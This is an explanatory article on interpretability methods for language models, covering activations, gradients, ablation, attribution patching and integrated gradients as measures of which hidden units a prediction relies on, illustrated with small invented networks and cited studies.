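# Gradients and activations as measures of which units a language model's prediction relies on

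## What activations and gradients say about a hidden unit

A language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a passage and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. It computes these probabilities through thousands or millions of intermediate numbers, called hidden units. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks arrive at their outputs, often start by asking which hidden units a particular prediction relies on. Two quantities take little enough computation to calculate for every unit at once. A unit's activation is its value on a given input, and its gradient is the rate at which the output changes as that value changes. Units with large activations often differ from those with large gradients, and neither quantity quite measures how much the prediction relies on a unit.

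### From text to a prediction

The last step of a language model produces one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to one. If the logit of "are" after "The parents" is 5 and the logit of "is" is 2, then "are" is e³, or about 20, times as probable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) study predictions of this kind in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, and take as their output the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one.

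Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds one vector for each token position, the residual stream, which starts as a learned vector for the token and changes only by addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer as two such additions, leaving out the normalisation steps that rescale the vector:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

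h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) block works on each position separately. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into logits.

Inside the MLP block, one matrix expands the residual vector into a much longer one, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate, and a second matrix projects the result back down. An MLP neuron is one coordinate of the long vector, read after the nonlinearity. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word "neuron" for these values. "Unit" covers a coordinate of any internal vector. The second matrix holds one fixed vector for each neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes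 a neuron as adding its activation times that vector to the residual stream. The size of the activation determines how much of the vector goes in, and its sign determines whether the vector is added or subtracted.

Many recent models, including Llama 3, use a gated version of the block. It multiplies the residual vector by two matrices instead of one, applies the nonlinearity to the first result only, and then multiplies the two results coordinate by coordinate. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), a study of neurons involved in safe behaviour, takes the neuron to be this product, before the projection back down. Since the second factor can have either sign, a gated neuron can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so "strongly on" has to mean large in absolute value. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe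 a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" both for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It does so through negative activations, and an automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

The first study of gradient concentration in language models used the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that processes text one token at a time and carries a vector of hidden units from each step to the next. Learned gates control how much old information stays in that vector and how much new information enters.

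### Activation, gradient and the backward pass

A forward pass, which runs the model once on an input, gives every activation. To compute a gradient, we also have to choose an output quantity, which here can be the logit difference between "are" and "is". If the gradient for a unit is 1.5, raising its activation by 0.01 and computing everything later in the network as usual raises the logit difference by about 0.015.

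For an MLP neuron, that change has a direct and an indirect source. The direct source is the neuron's fixed vector, which stays in the residual stream until the final matrix converts it into logits. Apart from normalisation, this part of the gradient is the same on every input. The indirect source is the later attention and MLP blocks, which take the altered residual stream as input. Their response depends on what else is in the stream, so the same neuron can have a large gradient on one sentence and a small one on another.

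The backward pass computes the gradient of every unit in the network in a single sweep, instead of estimating each one by nudging the unit and rerunning the model. It starts at the output and works towards the input, using the chain rule of calculus. A unit's gradient is the sum, over the later quantities it feeds into, of each quantity's gradient times the local rate at which the unit changes it. Suppose a unit feeds two later ones, changing the first at a rate of 2 and the second at a rate of −1, and these have gradients of 0.5 and 0.3. The unit's gradient is then 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7. Each layer's gradients can therefore be calculated from the local rates and the gradients already found for later layers. Training uses the same procedure, with the prediction error as the output and with the sweep extended to the network's weights.

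### Three questions about one unit

Three questions about a hidden unit are easy to confuse: whether it is strongly active, whether changing its activation would change the output, and how much it currently contributes to the output.

In an invented network with three units, the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" equals 0.05A − 3B + 1.5C, where A, B and C are the units' activations. Unit A is active for every sentence, unit B after singular subjects, and unit C after plural ones. On the prompt "The parents", the activations are 8, 0 and 2, so the logit difference is 0.4 + 0 + 3.0 = 3.4 in favour of "are".

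| Unit | Activation | Gradient | Gradient times activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (always on) | 8 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| B (singular subject) | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| C (plural subject) | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

A different unit has the highest value in each column. A is by far the most active unit, but the output barely depends on it. B is off and contributes nothing, but it has the largest gradient. Switching it on to a value of 1 would nearly eliminate the preference for "are". C accounts for most of the 3.4, though it has neither the largest activation nor the largest gradient. The last column multiplies each unit's gradient by its activation, which Ferrando and colleagues describe as a way to turn sensitivity into an estimate of importance.

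An inactive unit can have a large gradient even when its nonlinearity is ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero. The gradient in the table is taken with respect to the unit's value after the nonlinearity, so it depends only on the computation that follows. When a ReLU's input is negative, a small change in that input leaves the output at zero, but setting the output directly to another value could still change the prediction.

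Newer models mostly use smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU, which produce small non-zero outputs and non-zero slopes for negative inputs, so calling a unit "off" is imprecise. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, zeroed only the negative inputs to the nonlinearity in a small set of neurons chosen for their unusual output distributions. Performance on grammar tests fell sharply, but doing the same to many more neurons outside that set left it largely intact.

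The invented network exaggerates the gap between strength and influence. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert MLP blocks of the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on each forward pass. The model's loss (its average prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence at extreme values, above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. This is good evidence that weak activations matter little on average, but it doesn't show which strong ones matter for a given prediction, and it would not reveal a unit like B, whose absence is informative.

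Gradients describe the output's behaviour only near the current activation, so they can miss a unit's contribution. If we replace the toy network's term 1.5C with 3 × min(C, 1), C's effect levels off once C reaches 1. At C = 2 the unit still contributes 3.0, but its gradient is zero, and so is the product of gradient and activation. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, criticise gradient-based importance for being local in this way, and add that averaging over many inputs does not fix the problem. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that gradients in real transformers miss important parts of attention when attention weights have saturated, meaning that they are on a flat part of the softmax.

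### Ablation

Ablation directly tests what a unit does for a prediction. It replaces the unit's activation during the forward pass, runs the rest of the network, and compares the new output with the original. Three replacements are common. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over some collection of inputs. Resample ablation uses the unit's value on another input, either random or deliberately matched, such as "The parent" for "The parents".

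In the original toy network, "The parent" gives activations of 8, 1 and 0. If we average over the two prompts, the unit means are 8, 0.5 and 1. Ablating one unit at a time on "The parents" then changes the logit difference as follows.

| Unit | Set to zero | Set to its mean | Set to its value on "The parent" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (always on) | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| B (singular subject) | 0 | −1.5 | −3.0 |
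| C (plural subject) | −3.0 | −1.5 | −3.0 |

A unit's measured contribution depends on the value used to replace its activation. Under zero ablation, A appears to make a small contribution, although its value carries no information about number, and B appears to make none. But replacing B's value with its value on the singular prompt shows that the output depends on B staying off.

Units like B exist in trained models. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports on English-specific neurons whose average activation on English text was within about half a standard deviation of zero, while their average on other languages was about 1.5 standard deviations from their English average. Setting such a neuron to zero on English text therefore changes its activation very little, much less than setting it to its average on other languages.

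*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. How much this matters depends on how far activations normally are from zero. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), zero and mean ablation produced almost the same pattern of accuracy losses on grammar tests in five of seven model families, with correlations between 0.988 and 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2, whose average activations are often well away from zero. However, the replacement value in mean ablation was a single average over all units in all layers. In the five agreeing families that average was within about a thousandth of zero, so the two interventions were nearly identical and their close agreement is to be expected. Giving each unit its own mean would better test whether the choice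 of replacement value matters.

All three forms of ablation can do two kinds of damage, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the original value carried. Spoofing is the harm done when the replacement value carries misleading information or combines with the other activations in a way that never occurred in training. Only deletion bears on how much the model needed the unit. To separate the two, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement value that does the least damage. They tested GPT-2-small on sentences where the model must fill in the right one of two names. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling with random inputs, and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. This suggests that most of the damage from the usual ablations is spoofing. However, the components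 were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and overwriting a single neuron disturbs the network far less.

Ablation also takes a lot of computation, because each ablation needs its own forward pass. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on one prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron separately at each position. Testing them all would take 2.7 billion forward passes. Their gradient-based method estimates all these effects with two forward passes and one backward pass, and they use the estimates to make a shortlist that can then be checked by ablation.

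### The premise behind measuring concentration

Once every unit has a score, we can check whether a few units hold most of the total or whether it is spread over many. Saphra and Lopez (2019) did this for an LSTM with two layers of 200 units each in *Sparsity Emerges Naturally in Neural Language Models*. They looked at gradients because they reasoned that if a network relies heavily on a small number of units for a prediction, the gradient will be highly concentrated on those units. They treat concentrated activations separately, as a sign that a few units hold most of a representation.

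The premise is plausible and fits the common practice of using gradients to find relevant units, but Saphra and Lopez assume it and did not ablate units to check. The toy network shows two ways it can fail. A network can rely on a unit whose effect has levelled off, so that the gradient there is zero. It can also have a large gradient at a unit that currently contributes nothing, as with B. Whether the prediction "relies on" such a unit is debatable, because resampling the unit changes the prediction but zero ablation does not. The premise also states only that reliance implies a concentrated gradient, while anyone who measures a concentrated gradient wants to infer reliance from it. That inference is a hypothesis about trained networks, and its truth depends on how often they contain units like these.

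## Choosing the output to differentiate and the units to score

Before computing a gradient, we have to choose an output quantity to differentiate and a set of units to score. Either choice can change which units look important and how concentrated the scores look, even though the model is the same. Most of the differences between output quantities already appear at the last hidden vector, where the gradient has an exact formula.

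### The gradient at the last hidden vector

Let h be the vector that the final matrix converts into logits. The matrix holds one output vector w_v for each token v, and the token's logit is the dot product w_v · h (multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results). Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives the log probability of a token y:

log p(y) = w_y · h − log Σ_v exp(w_v · h)

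The gradient of the first term with respect to h is w_y. The gradient of the second is a weighted sum of all the output vectors, and the weights turn out to be the softmax probabilities. So:

∂ log p(y) / ∂h = w_y − Σ_v p(v) w_v

The gradient of log p(y) with respect to the final matrix's input is token y's output vector minus the probability-weighted mean of all output vectors. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) derives the same formula with the signs reversed, because it differentiates the training loss, −log p(y). Real models normalise the residual stream before the final matrix, so the formula is exact for the normalised vector. Computing the gradient for the vector before normalisation requires one more backward step.

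An invented model has three tokens and two units in h. The first unit represents number (positive for plural) and the second represents tense (positive for present). The output vectors are (1, 1) for "are", (−1, 1) for "is" and (1, −1) for "were". After "The sheep", the main uncertainty is whether the verb is singular or plural, and after "My parents", it is whether the verb is present or past.

| Prompt | Activations (number, tense) | p(are) | p(is) | p(were) | Gradient of log p(are) |
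| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The sheep" | 0.35, 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6, 0.2 |
| "My parents" | 0.90, 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2, 0.6 |

For "The sheep", the mean output vector is 0.6 × (1, 1) + 0.3 × (−1, 1) + 0.1 × (1, −1) = (0.4, 0.8). Subtracting it from (1, 1) leaves (0.6, 0.2).

"Are" has the same probability after both prompts, but the number unit has the larger gradient after one prompt and the tense unit after the other. The larger gradient is on whichever unit separates "are" from its main competitor. After "The sheep", the tense unit is more active than the number unit but has the smaller gradient, because "were" already has little probability.

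We can rewrite the formula to separate the gradient's size from its direction:

∂ log p(y) / ∂h = (1 − p(y)) × (w_y − m)

Here m is the average of the competing tokens' output vectors, each weighted by its token's share of the remaining probability. The second bracket determines how the gradient divides among the units, and the first only scales it. The first bracket is 0.4 in the example but 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99, so an average of raw gradients over many prompts mostly reflects the uncertain predictions.

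The context affects this gradient only through the next-token probabilities, so two passages with the same probabilities have the same gradient at h, even if the model computed those probabilities in quite different ways. A concentrated gradient at this layer is therefore evidence about the output matrix and the competing tokens, but only weak evidence about how the model used the context. The gradient of the difference between two logits is w_a − w_b, which doesn't depend on the context.

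In earlier layers, the gradient depends on the context through the later attention and MLP blocks. Katz and colleagues point out that it also includes the output-layer vector, because the residual connections carry that vector back to every earlier layer. For an MLP neuron, the direct part of the gradient is the dot product of the output-layer vector and the neuron's own fixed vector. For a log probability, unlike a logit difference, this direct part therefore changes with the competing tokens.

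### What each output quantity measures

In the same invented model, the common choices of output can give very different gradients. Each entry lists the gradients for the number unit and the tense unit.

| Output quantity | "The sheep" | "My parents" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log probability of the top token ("are") | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.6 |
| Log probability of the actual next token, if it is "were" | 0.6, −1.8 | 0.2, −1.4 |
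| Margin between the top two tokens | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Logit of "are" minus logit of "is" | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Sum of the top two logits | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

Scores based on the log probability of the top token measure how much each unit favours that token over all the others combined. This output needs no labels or hand-picked alternatives, so it is convenient for large searches. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel et al., 2026) uses it to score neurons in Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts.

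Using the top token as the target can mislead when many continuations are plausible. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small Llama model translating Dante. For "mondo", the model gives a high probability to "world", so the top token is a sensible target. For a phrase with no word-for-word equivalent, each of the leading tokens begins a different phrasing, so scores computed for one of them explain a fairly arbitrary choice.

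The log probability of the token that actually came next is the training objective, and it is the natural quantity to differentiate when studying errors. But it is a poor guide to what the model relied on when the model expected a different token. If "The sheep" continues with "were", the tense unit gets a gradient of −1.8, three times the size of the number unit's 0.6. The negative sign means that slightly increasing the tense unit's activation would make "were" less likely. A ranking by absolute value would ignore the sign and put the tense unit first.

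The margin between the top two tokens is the difference between their logits or, equivalently, their log probabilities, since the normalising term cancels. It shows what decides between two tokens when they are close, but the pair being compared can change from prompt to prompt, as it does in the table. If the second token is a synonym of the first or the same word with a capital letter, the scores describe that minor choice and leave out why the model ranked such words highly.

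The logit difference between two named answers keeps the comparison fixed, so it suits controlled experiments such as the subject-verb tests of Arora and colleagues. However, units that raise both logits equally get a gradient of zero at the last layer. For example, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", at 65% probability. One path in the model promotes sports in general, including both basketball and football, and another promotes basketball and suppresses football. Subtracting the "football" logit from the "basketball" logit would keep the effect of the second path and largely cancel that of the first. A logit difference can also be large when both answers are very unlikely.

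Open-ended questions often have no obvious wrong answer whose logit can be subtracted. For "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues use the sum of the five highest logits and keep neurons that account for at least 0.5% of it. This sum measures support for the leading candidates as a group, so a unit's effects can cancel out if it raises some candidates and lowers others. The number unit on "The sheep", for example, raises "are" exactly as much as it lowers "is". In a real model the cancellation is usually only partial, and the Texas circuit still included three neurons that Arora and colleagues labelled "say Austin".

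A unit can also score highly on a sum of logits, or on a single token's logit, without affecting the prediction, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each influence before combining them, so that influences on different candidates don't cancel, and they weight each logit by its token's probability.

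The KL divergence, the usual measure of change in the whole distribution, has a gradient of zero for every unit at the unperturbed input. Liu and colleagues explain that the divergence has its minimum there, since it is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. They use its curvature instead. To second order, a small change δ in h causes a divergence of ½ δᵀFδ, where F is the covariance matrix of the output vectors under the predicted probabilities. They find the direction in which F is largest and differentiate the component of h along it. On "The sheep" this direction is about (0.97, −0.23), so it lies mostly along the number unit.

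They also propose differentiating the length of h as a measure of confidence, because lengthening h without changing its direction makes the distribution sharper. They tested both outputs by scoring input tokens and then removing them. The two outputs significantly outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. This supports using the whole distribution when there are many good continuations, though they did not test it on hidden units.

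The effect of this choice depends on the task. In Shilov and colleagues' neuron search, using the top token, the actual next token or the margin gave broadly similar coverage. Most differences should be larger in studies that compare particular answers, where the question determines which units should cancel.

### Why the axes matter

A unit's score is a score for one axis of an internal vector, and there is less reason to think the axes are meaningful in the residual stream than in some other vectors. If we rotate the whole residual stream and adjust every matrix that writes to it or reads from it to compensate, the model computes the same outputs, leaving aside details of normalisation. But a 45-degree rotation can turn a gradient of (2, 0), all on one unit, into (1.41, 1.41), spread evenly over two. The gradient's concentration on one unit therefore can't be a fact about what the model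 computes.

The same trick fails inside an MLP block because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation changes the result, so the neuron axes are part of the computation. Arora and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture encourages features to line up with individual coordinates.

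The nonlinearity fixes the axes but not the scale along them. In a gated block, we can double the weights that produce a neuron's second, purely linear factor and halve the neuron's output weights. The model's outputs stay the same, while the neuron's activation doubles and its gradient halves. Rankings by activation alone or gradient alone therefore depend partly on the arbitrary scale that training settled on. Multiplying the activation by the gradient removes this dependence.

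Residual axes are not perfectly arbitrary in trained models. In a LessWrong post, Caples and Neuhaus describe how residual coordinates differ widely in scale, although the architecture gives no theoretical reason to expect this. Anthropic researchers had earlier ruled out several causes and concluded that the optimiser Adam was probably responsible, because it rescales each coordinate's updates separately. A few residual coordinates can therefore stand out more because of the training procedure than because of the prediction being studied.

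### Neurons, outputs, heads and learned features

An MLP block's output is a vector in the residual stream, and each of its coordinates mixes contributions from every neuron in the block. The neurons and the output carry the same contribution to the stream, but an effect can look much more concentrated in one than in the other. Arora and colleagues scored both on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The neuron scores had a wider spread and more extreme outliers, and it took far fewer neurons than output coordinates to produce a given effect. The top-scoring neurons were spread fairly evenly through the model's depth, whereas the top-scoring output coordinates were mostly in the last two layers. Arora and colleagues suggest that the privileged basis explains the difference. This fits the rotation argument, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the basis, because the model also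 has more neurons than output coordinates.

An attention layer runs several operations in parallel, called heads, each of which produces a vector. The gradient for a head is therefore also a vector, but we can get a single score by multiplying gradient by activation for each coordinate of the head's output and adding up the results. Rotating the axes doesn't change this total. Heads are much coarser units than neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and 458,752 MLP neurons at each token position, so a few heads are a much larger fraction of all heads than a few neurons are of all neurons.

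Many researchers have moved from neurons to learned features, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated inputs. A leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder to extract more interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation vector x as a longer list of feature values f, and then reconstructs x from them:

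f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x ≈ W_dec f + b_pre

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on feature activity, so only a small share of the features are active on any input. Each feature has a fixed direction, one column of W_dec. The feature's gradient is the dot product of that direction with the gradient with respect to x, and multiplying this gradient by the feature's value gives its gradient-times-activation score.

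Learned features complicate any measurement of concentration in two ways. First, they reconstruct x imperfectly, so some of the output may depend on the part of x they miss. Arora and colleagues therefore score the reconstruction error as a separate unit. Second, the training penalty is designed to keep most features inactive, and an inactive feature's gradient times activation is always zero, however the model uses x. The penalty therefore produces some of the measured concentration.

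*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* adds that a typical autoencoder feature combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes it hard to trace how earlier features produced it. A transcoder instead learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders whose features can write to all later layers, with around a hundred features active per token position. When they replaced the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with their largest version, the top next-token prediction matched the original model's in about 50% of test cases. These units come from an approximation of the model, so conclusions about them need to be checked against the model itself.

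In several studies from late 2026, researchers argue that the field moved too far away from neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, attributes the confusing neurons in an influential early image model mainly to architectural problems and weak tools. Tigges and colleagues report that most neurons they studied in a Qwen model have either a single role or one role that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

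That last result can hold even if a neuron has unrelated functions on different inputs, and it is the more relevant result for scoring a single prediction. Whether we can describe a unit's meaning is also a separate question from whether the prediction relies on it. A privileged basis is enough to make concentration across neurons well defined, even if nobody can say what the neurons represent.

Researchers who score neurons often leave some out. Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons from their Llama 3.1 8B Instruct circuits because these appeared in every dataset and at many token positions. Shilov and colleagues excluded 17 neurons in the base version of the model that ranked among the most important in their layer on more than 20% of prompts. At least three neurons are on both lists. Such neurons may well matter to the predictions, but they do little to explain how one prediction differs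 from another. Shilov and colleagues also left out the last two layers, where the scores seemed less concentrated even on single prompts. Exclusions like these affect any measure of how concentrated the scores are.

### Which token position to score

A transformer computes every unit once at each token position, and each copy has its own activation and gradient. Arora and colleagues treat the copies as distinct units. In sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb must agree with the first noun, one layer-19 neuron had an average score of 0.151 at the first noun, 0.037 at the preposition and 0.091 at the second noun, just before the verb. Among the other high-scoring neurons, those at the first noun and the preposition were generally middle-layer neurons that represent the noun's grammatical number, while those at the second noun included neurons in very late layers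 that represent the verb's number.

Scoring units only at the final position is simpler, but it would miss computation at earlier positions. Shilov and colleagues accept this limitation in their search, giving the example of "2+5=", where some neurons might process the numbers at earlier positions and others might add them at the end.

In the last layer, neurons at earlier positions have a gradient of exactly zero for the final prediction, because no later attention layer can move their output to the final position. Scoring every position therefore adds thousands of zeros that reflect only the architecture. Summing a neuron's scores over positions can also cancel effects of opposite sign.

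Averaging gradients over positions can also be unreliable, because positions with very noisy gradients can corrupt the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report early results in which this happened to a technique that weights many positions equally. The readouts improved when learned weights discarded the worst groups. It is safer to keep scores separate by position at first and check whether a few positions dominate.

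### Gradients for units and gradients for weights

Training uses gradients for the model's weights, which are easy to confuse with gradients for its units. The invented network in the previous section computed 0.05A − 3B + 1.5C from activations of 8, 0 and 2. The gradients for its units are the weights (0.05, −3 and 1.5), and the gradients for its weights are the activations (8, 0 and 2). Unit B has the largest gradient in magnitude, but its weight has a gradient of zero because changing that weight has no effect while B is off.

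Katz and colleagues explain how weight gradients combine activations from the forward pass with unit gradients from the backward pass. Suppose a weight matrix turns an input vector x into an output vector z, and δ is the gradient with respect to z. At one token position, the gradient for the weight from input i to output k is x_i × δ_k. The matrix of these products is the outer product of x and δ, and the weight gradient for a longer prompt is the sum of these matrices over all positions. For an MLP neuron at a single position, the sum of each outgoing weight times its gradient is exactly the neuron's gradient times its activation.

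Katz and colleagues used this structure to study how training stores information, for example when they edited a model to complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris". They describe an "imprint and shift" mechanism. The update to an MLP block's first matrix adds or subtracts copies of the block's inputs, which changes how strongly its neurons respond to similar inputs. The update to the second matrix moves the block's output towards the new target token. These gradients describe how a training step would change the model, whereas unit gradients describe how the current prediction responds to the model's activations.

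A weight gradient of low rank is poor evidence that a prediction relies on few units, because the length of the prompt limits the rank. Each outer product has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single vector, so a prompt of n tokens gives a weight gradient of rank n at most. A ten-token prompt gives a rank of ten or less, even if the matrix has thousands of rows and columns and every unit in the layer contributes equally.

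## Computing gradient-based scores

Researchers have several ways of turning gradients into scores for units. The methods mostly agree about units that act alone, and disagree about units that can stand in for each other. An invented network with five units has both kinds:

f = 0.1a + 2b + min(c + d, 1) + 3e

The activations are 10, 1, 1, 1 and 0, so f = 1 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 4. Units c and d duplicate each other, because either one alone brings the third term to its maximum of 1.

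| Unit | Activation | Raw gradient | Gradient times activation | Integrated gradients from zero | Loss when removed alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| d | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| e | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The last column shows how much f falls when we set one unit to zero and leave the others alone. Setting c and d to zero at once lowers f by 1.

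### Raw gradient and gradient times activation

Computing raw gradients takes one forward pass and one backward pass, however many units we score. In the example, unit e ranks first, although it is off and adds nothing to the output. Its gradient is 30 times that of unit a, which adds 1.

Multiplying the gradient by the activation turns a rate into an estimated effect. The estimate is a first-order Taylor approximation, which replaces the curve relating f to a unit's activation h_i with its tangent at the current value:

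f(with h_i set to 0) ≈ f − h_i × ∂f/∂h_i

The product therefore estimates how much f would fall under zero ablation, without any further passes. The estimate is exact when f changes at a constant rate as the activation goes from its current value to zero. This holds for every unit in the example, including c, because lowering c by any amount leaves f unchanged as long as d stays at 1.

If the rate changes on the way, the estimate can be too small or too large. It is too small for a unit whose effect has levelled off, like the unit in the term 3 × min(C, 1), which scored zero although removing it would cost 3. It is too large for a unit that has only just begun to matter. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, describe a unit y that affects the output through max(y − 1, 0). At y = 1.01 the output is 0.01, but the gradient is 1 and the product is 1.01, about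 a hundred times the whole output. (Their own version puts y just below 1, where the gradient is in fact zero. The overshoot appears just above it.)

Overwriting a neuron before its nonlinearity has the same effect as overwriting it after, provided the two values correspond, but the gradient-based estimate of that effect also depends on where we read the neuron. Kramár and colleagues read neurons after the nonlinearity because the output is closer to a linear function of that value.

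### Attribution patching

Zero is only one possible replacement. To estimate the effect of swapping in the unit's value from a second prompt x′, we multiply the gradient by the difference between the two activations:

score_i = (h_i(x) − h_i(x′)) × ∂f(x)/∂h_i

Researchers call this attribution patching because it approximates activation patching, which is resample ablation with a chosen second prompt. Some papers subtract in the other order, which flips the sign. The method takes a forward pass on each prompt and a backward pass on the first. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out that the scoring step is a single line of PyTorch code.

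Suppose the second prompt gives activations of 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0.5, so that f is 2.5. The scores for the original prompt are then 0, 2, 0, 0 and −1.5. Unit a now scores 0 because it has the same value on both prompts. Unit e now has a score even though it is off on the original prompt, because f would be 1.5 higher if e took its value from the second prompt. The scores add up to 0.5, while the two outputs differ by 1.5. The remaining 1 comes from c and d, which are both on for the original prompt and off for the second.

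The same calculation can score the connection between two components. Edge attribution patching multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input, so every connection can be scored from the same three passes.

If a unit scores 2 on one prompt pair and −2 on another, the two scores cancel when we average over many pairs. Kramár and colleagues therefore take absolute values before averaging. This loses the direction of the effect, but they don't need the direction to find units worth checking. Overestimating a unit wastes one forward pass, since the check will show that the unit does little, whereas they may never check a unit they underestimate. Most of their work therefore goes into finding and fixing underestimates.

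### Saturation

A unit is saturated when small changes to it no longer change the output, even though removing it would. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate this with a one-variable network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), or min(x, 1). As x goes from 0 to 2, the output goes from 0 to 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero. They require that if an input and a baseline differ in one variable and produce different outputs, that variable must get a non-zero score. Gradients and gradient times activation both fail this requirement.

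Units c and d together saturate the same function that a single variable saturates in Sundararajan and colleagues' network. Removing that variable changes the output, so a score of zero is wrong, but removing c alone changes nothing, so zero is the correct score for that removal. The zeros for c and d are misleading only as a description of the pair, because they suggest that removing both units would also leave the output unchanged.

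Ablating one unit at a time has the same limitation, so it can't show which score is better here. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared several scores with the effects of ablating single filters (groups of units that detect the same pattern) in an image classifier. Gradient times activation had a correlation of 0.92 with the ablation effects, against 0.79 for their own method, conductance. They discount this result because, they argue, removing filters one at a time is much like taking a gradient in large steps. That is a fair objection if we want to know what a prediction relies on as a whole, but the 0.92 can be taken at face value if we only want to predict the effects of ablating single units.

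Testing every combination of units would solve the problem, but n units have 2ⁿ subsets. Methods that handle saturation instead use less computation to give c and d some credit for their joint effect.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced for scoring a network's inputs, measures the gradient at many points between a baseline and the actual values. Applied to a vector of activations h with baseline h′, the score is:

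IG_i = (h_i − h′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(h′ + α(h − h′))/∂h_i dα

The integral is the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual activations, and the first factor is the change in unit i's activation along that line. With a zero baseline, the activations in the example at point α are α × (10, 1, 1, 1, 0), so c + d = 2α. The third term of f grows until α reaches 0.5 and then stays constant. The gradients for c and d are therefore both 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, which averages to 0.5. The gradients for a, b and e are constant, so their scores are the same as under gradient times activation.

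The five scores add up to 4, the difference between f at the actual activations and f at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. The gradient-times-activation scores add up to 3 because they leave out the part that c and d produce together.

A computer replaces the integral with an average over m points:

IG_i ≈ (h_i − h′_i) × (1/m) × Σ ∂f(h′ + (k/m)(h − h′))/∂h_i, for k = 1 to m

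Completeness provides a check on this approximation. With five steps in the example, two of the five points come before the kink, so c and d score 0.4 each and the sum is 3.8. With 25 steps, they score 0.48 each and the sum is 3.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the error within 5%, and they recommend adding steps until the sum is close enough. A translation model needed 100 to 1,000 steps because it was highly nonlinear. Arora and colleagues used ten steps on Llama 3.1 8B when they compared integrated gradients with RelP, so numerical error may explain part of the difference they found.

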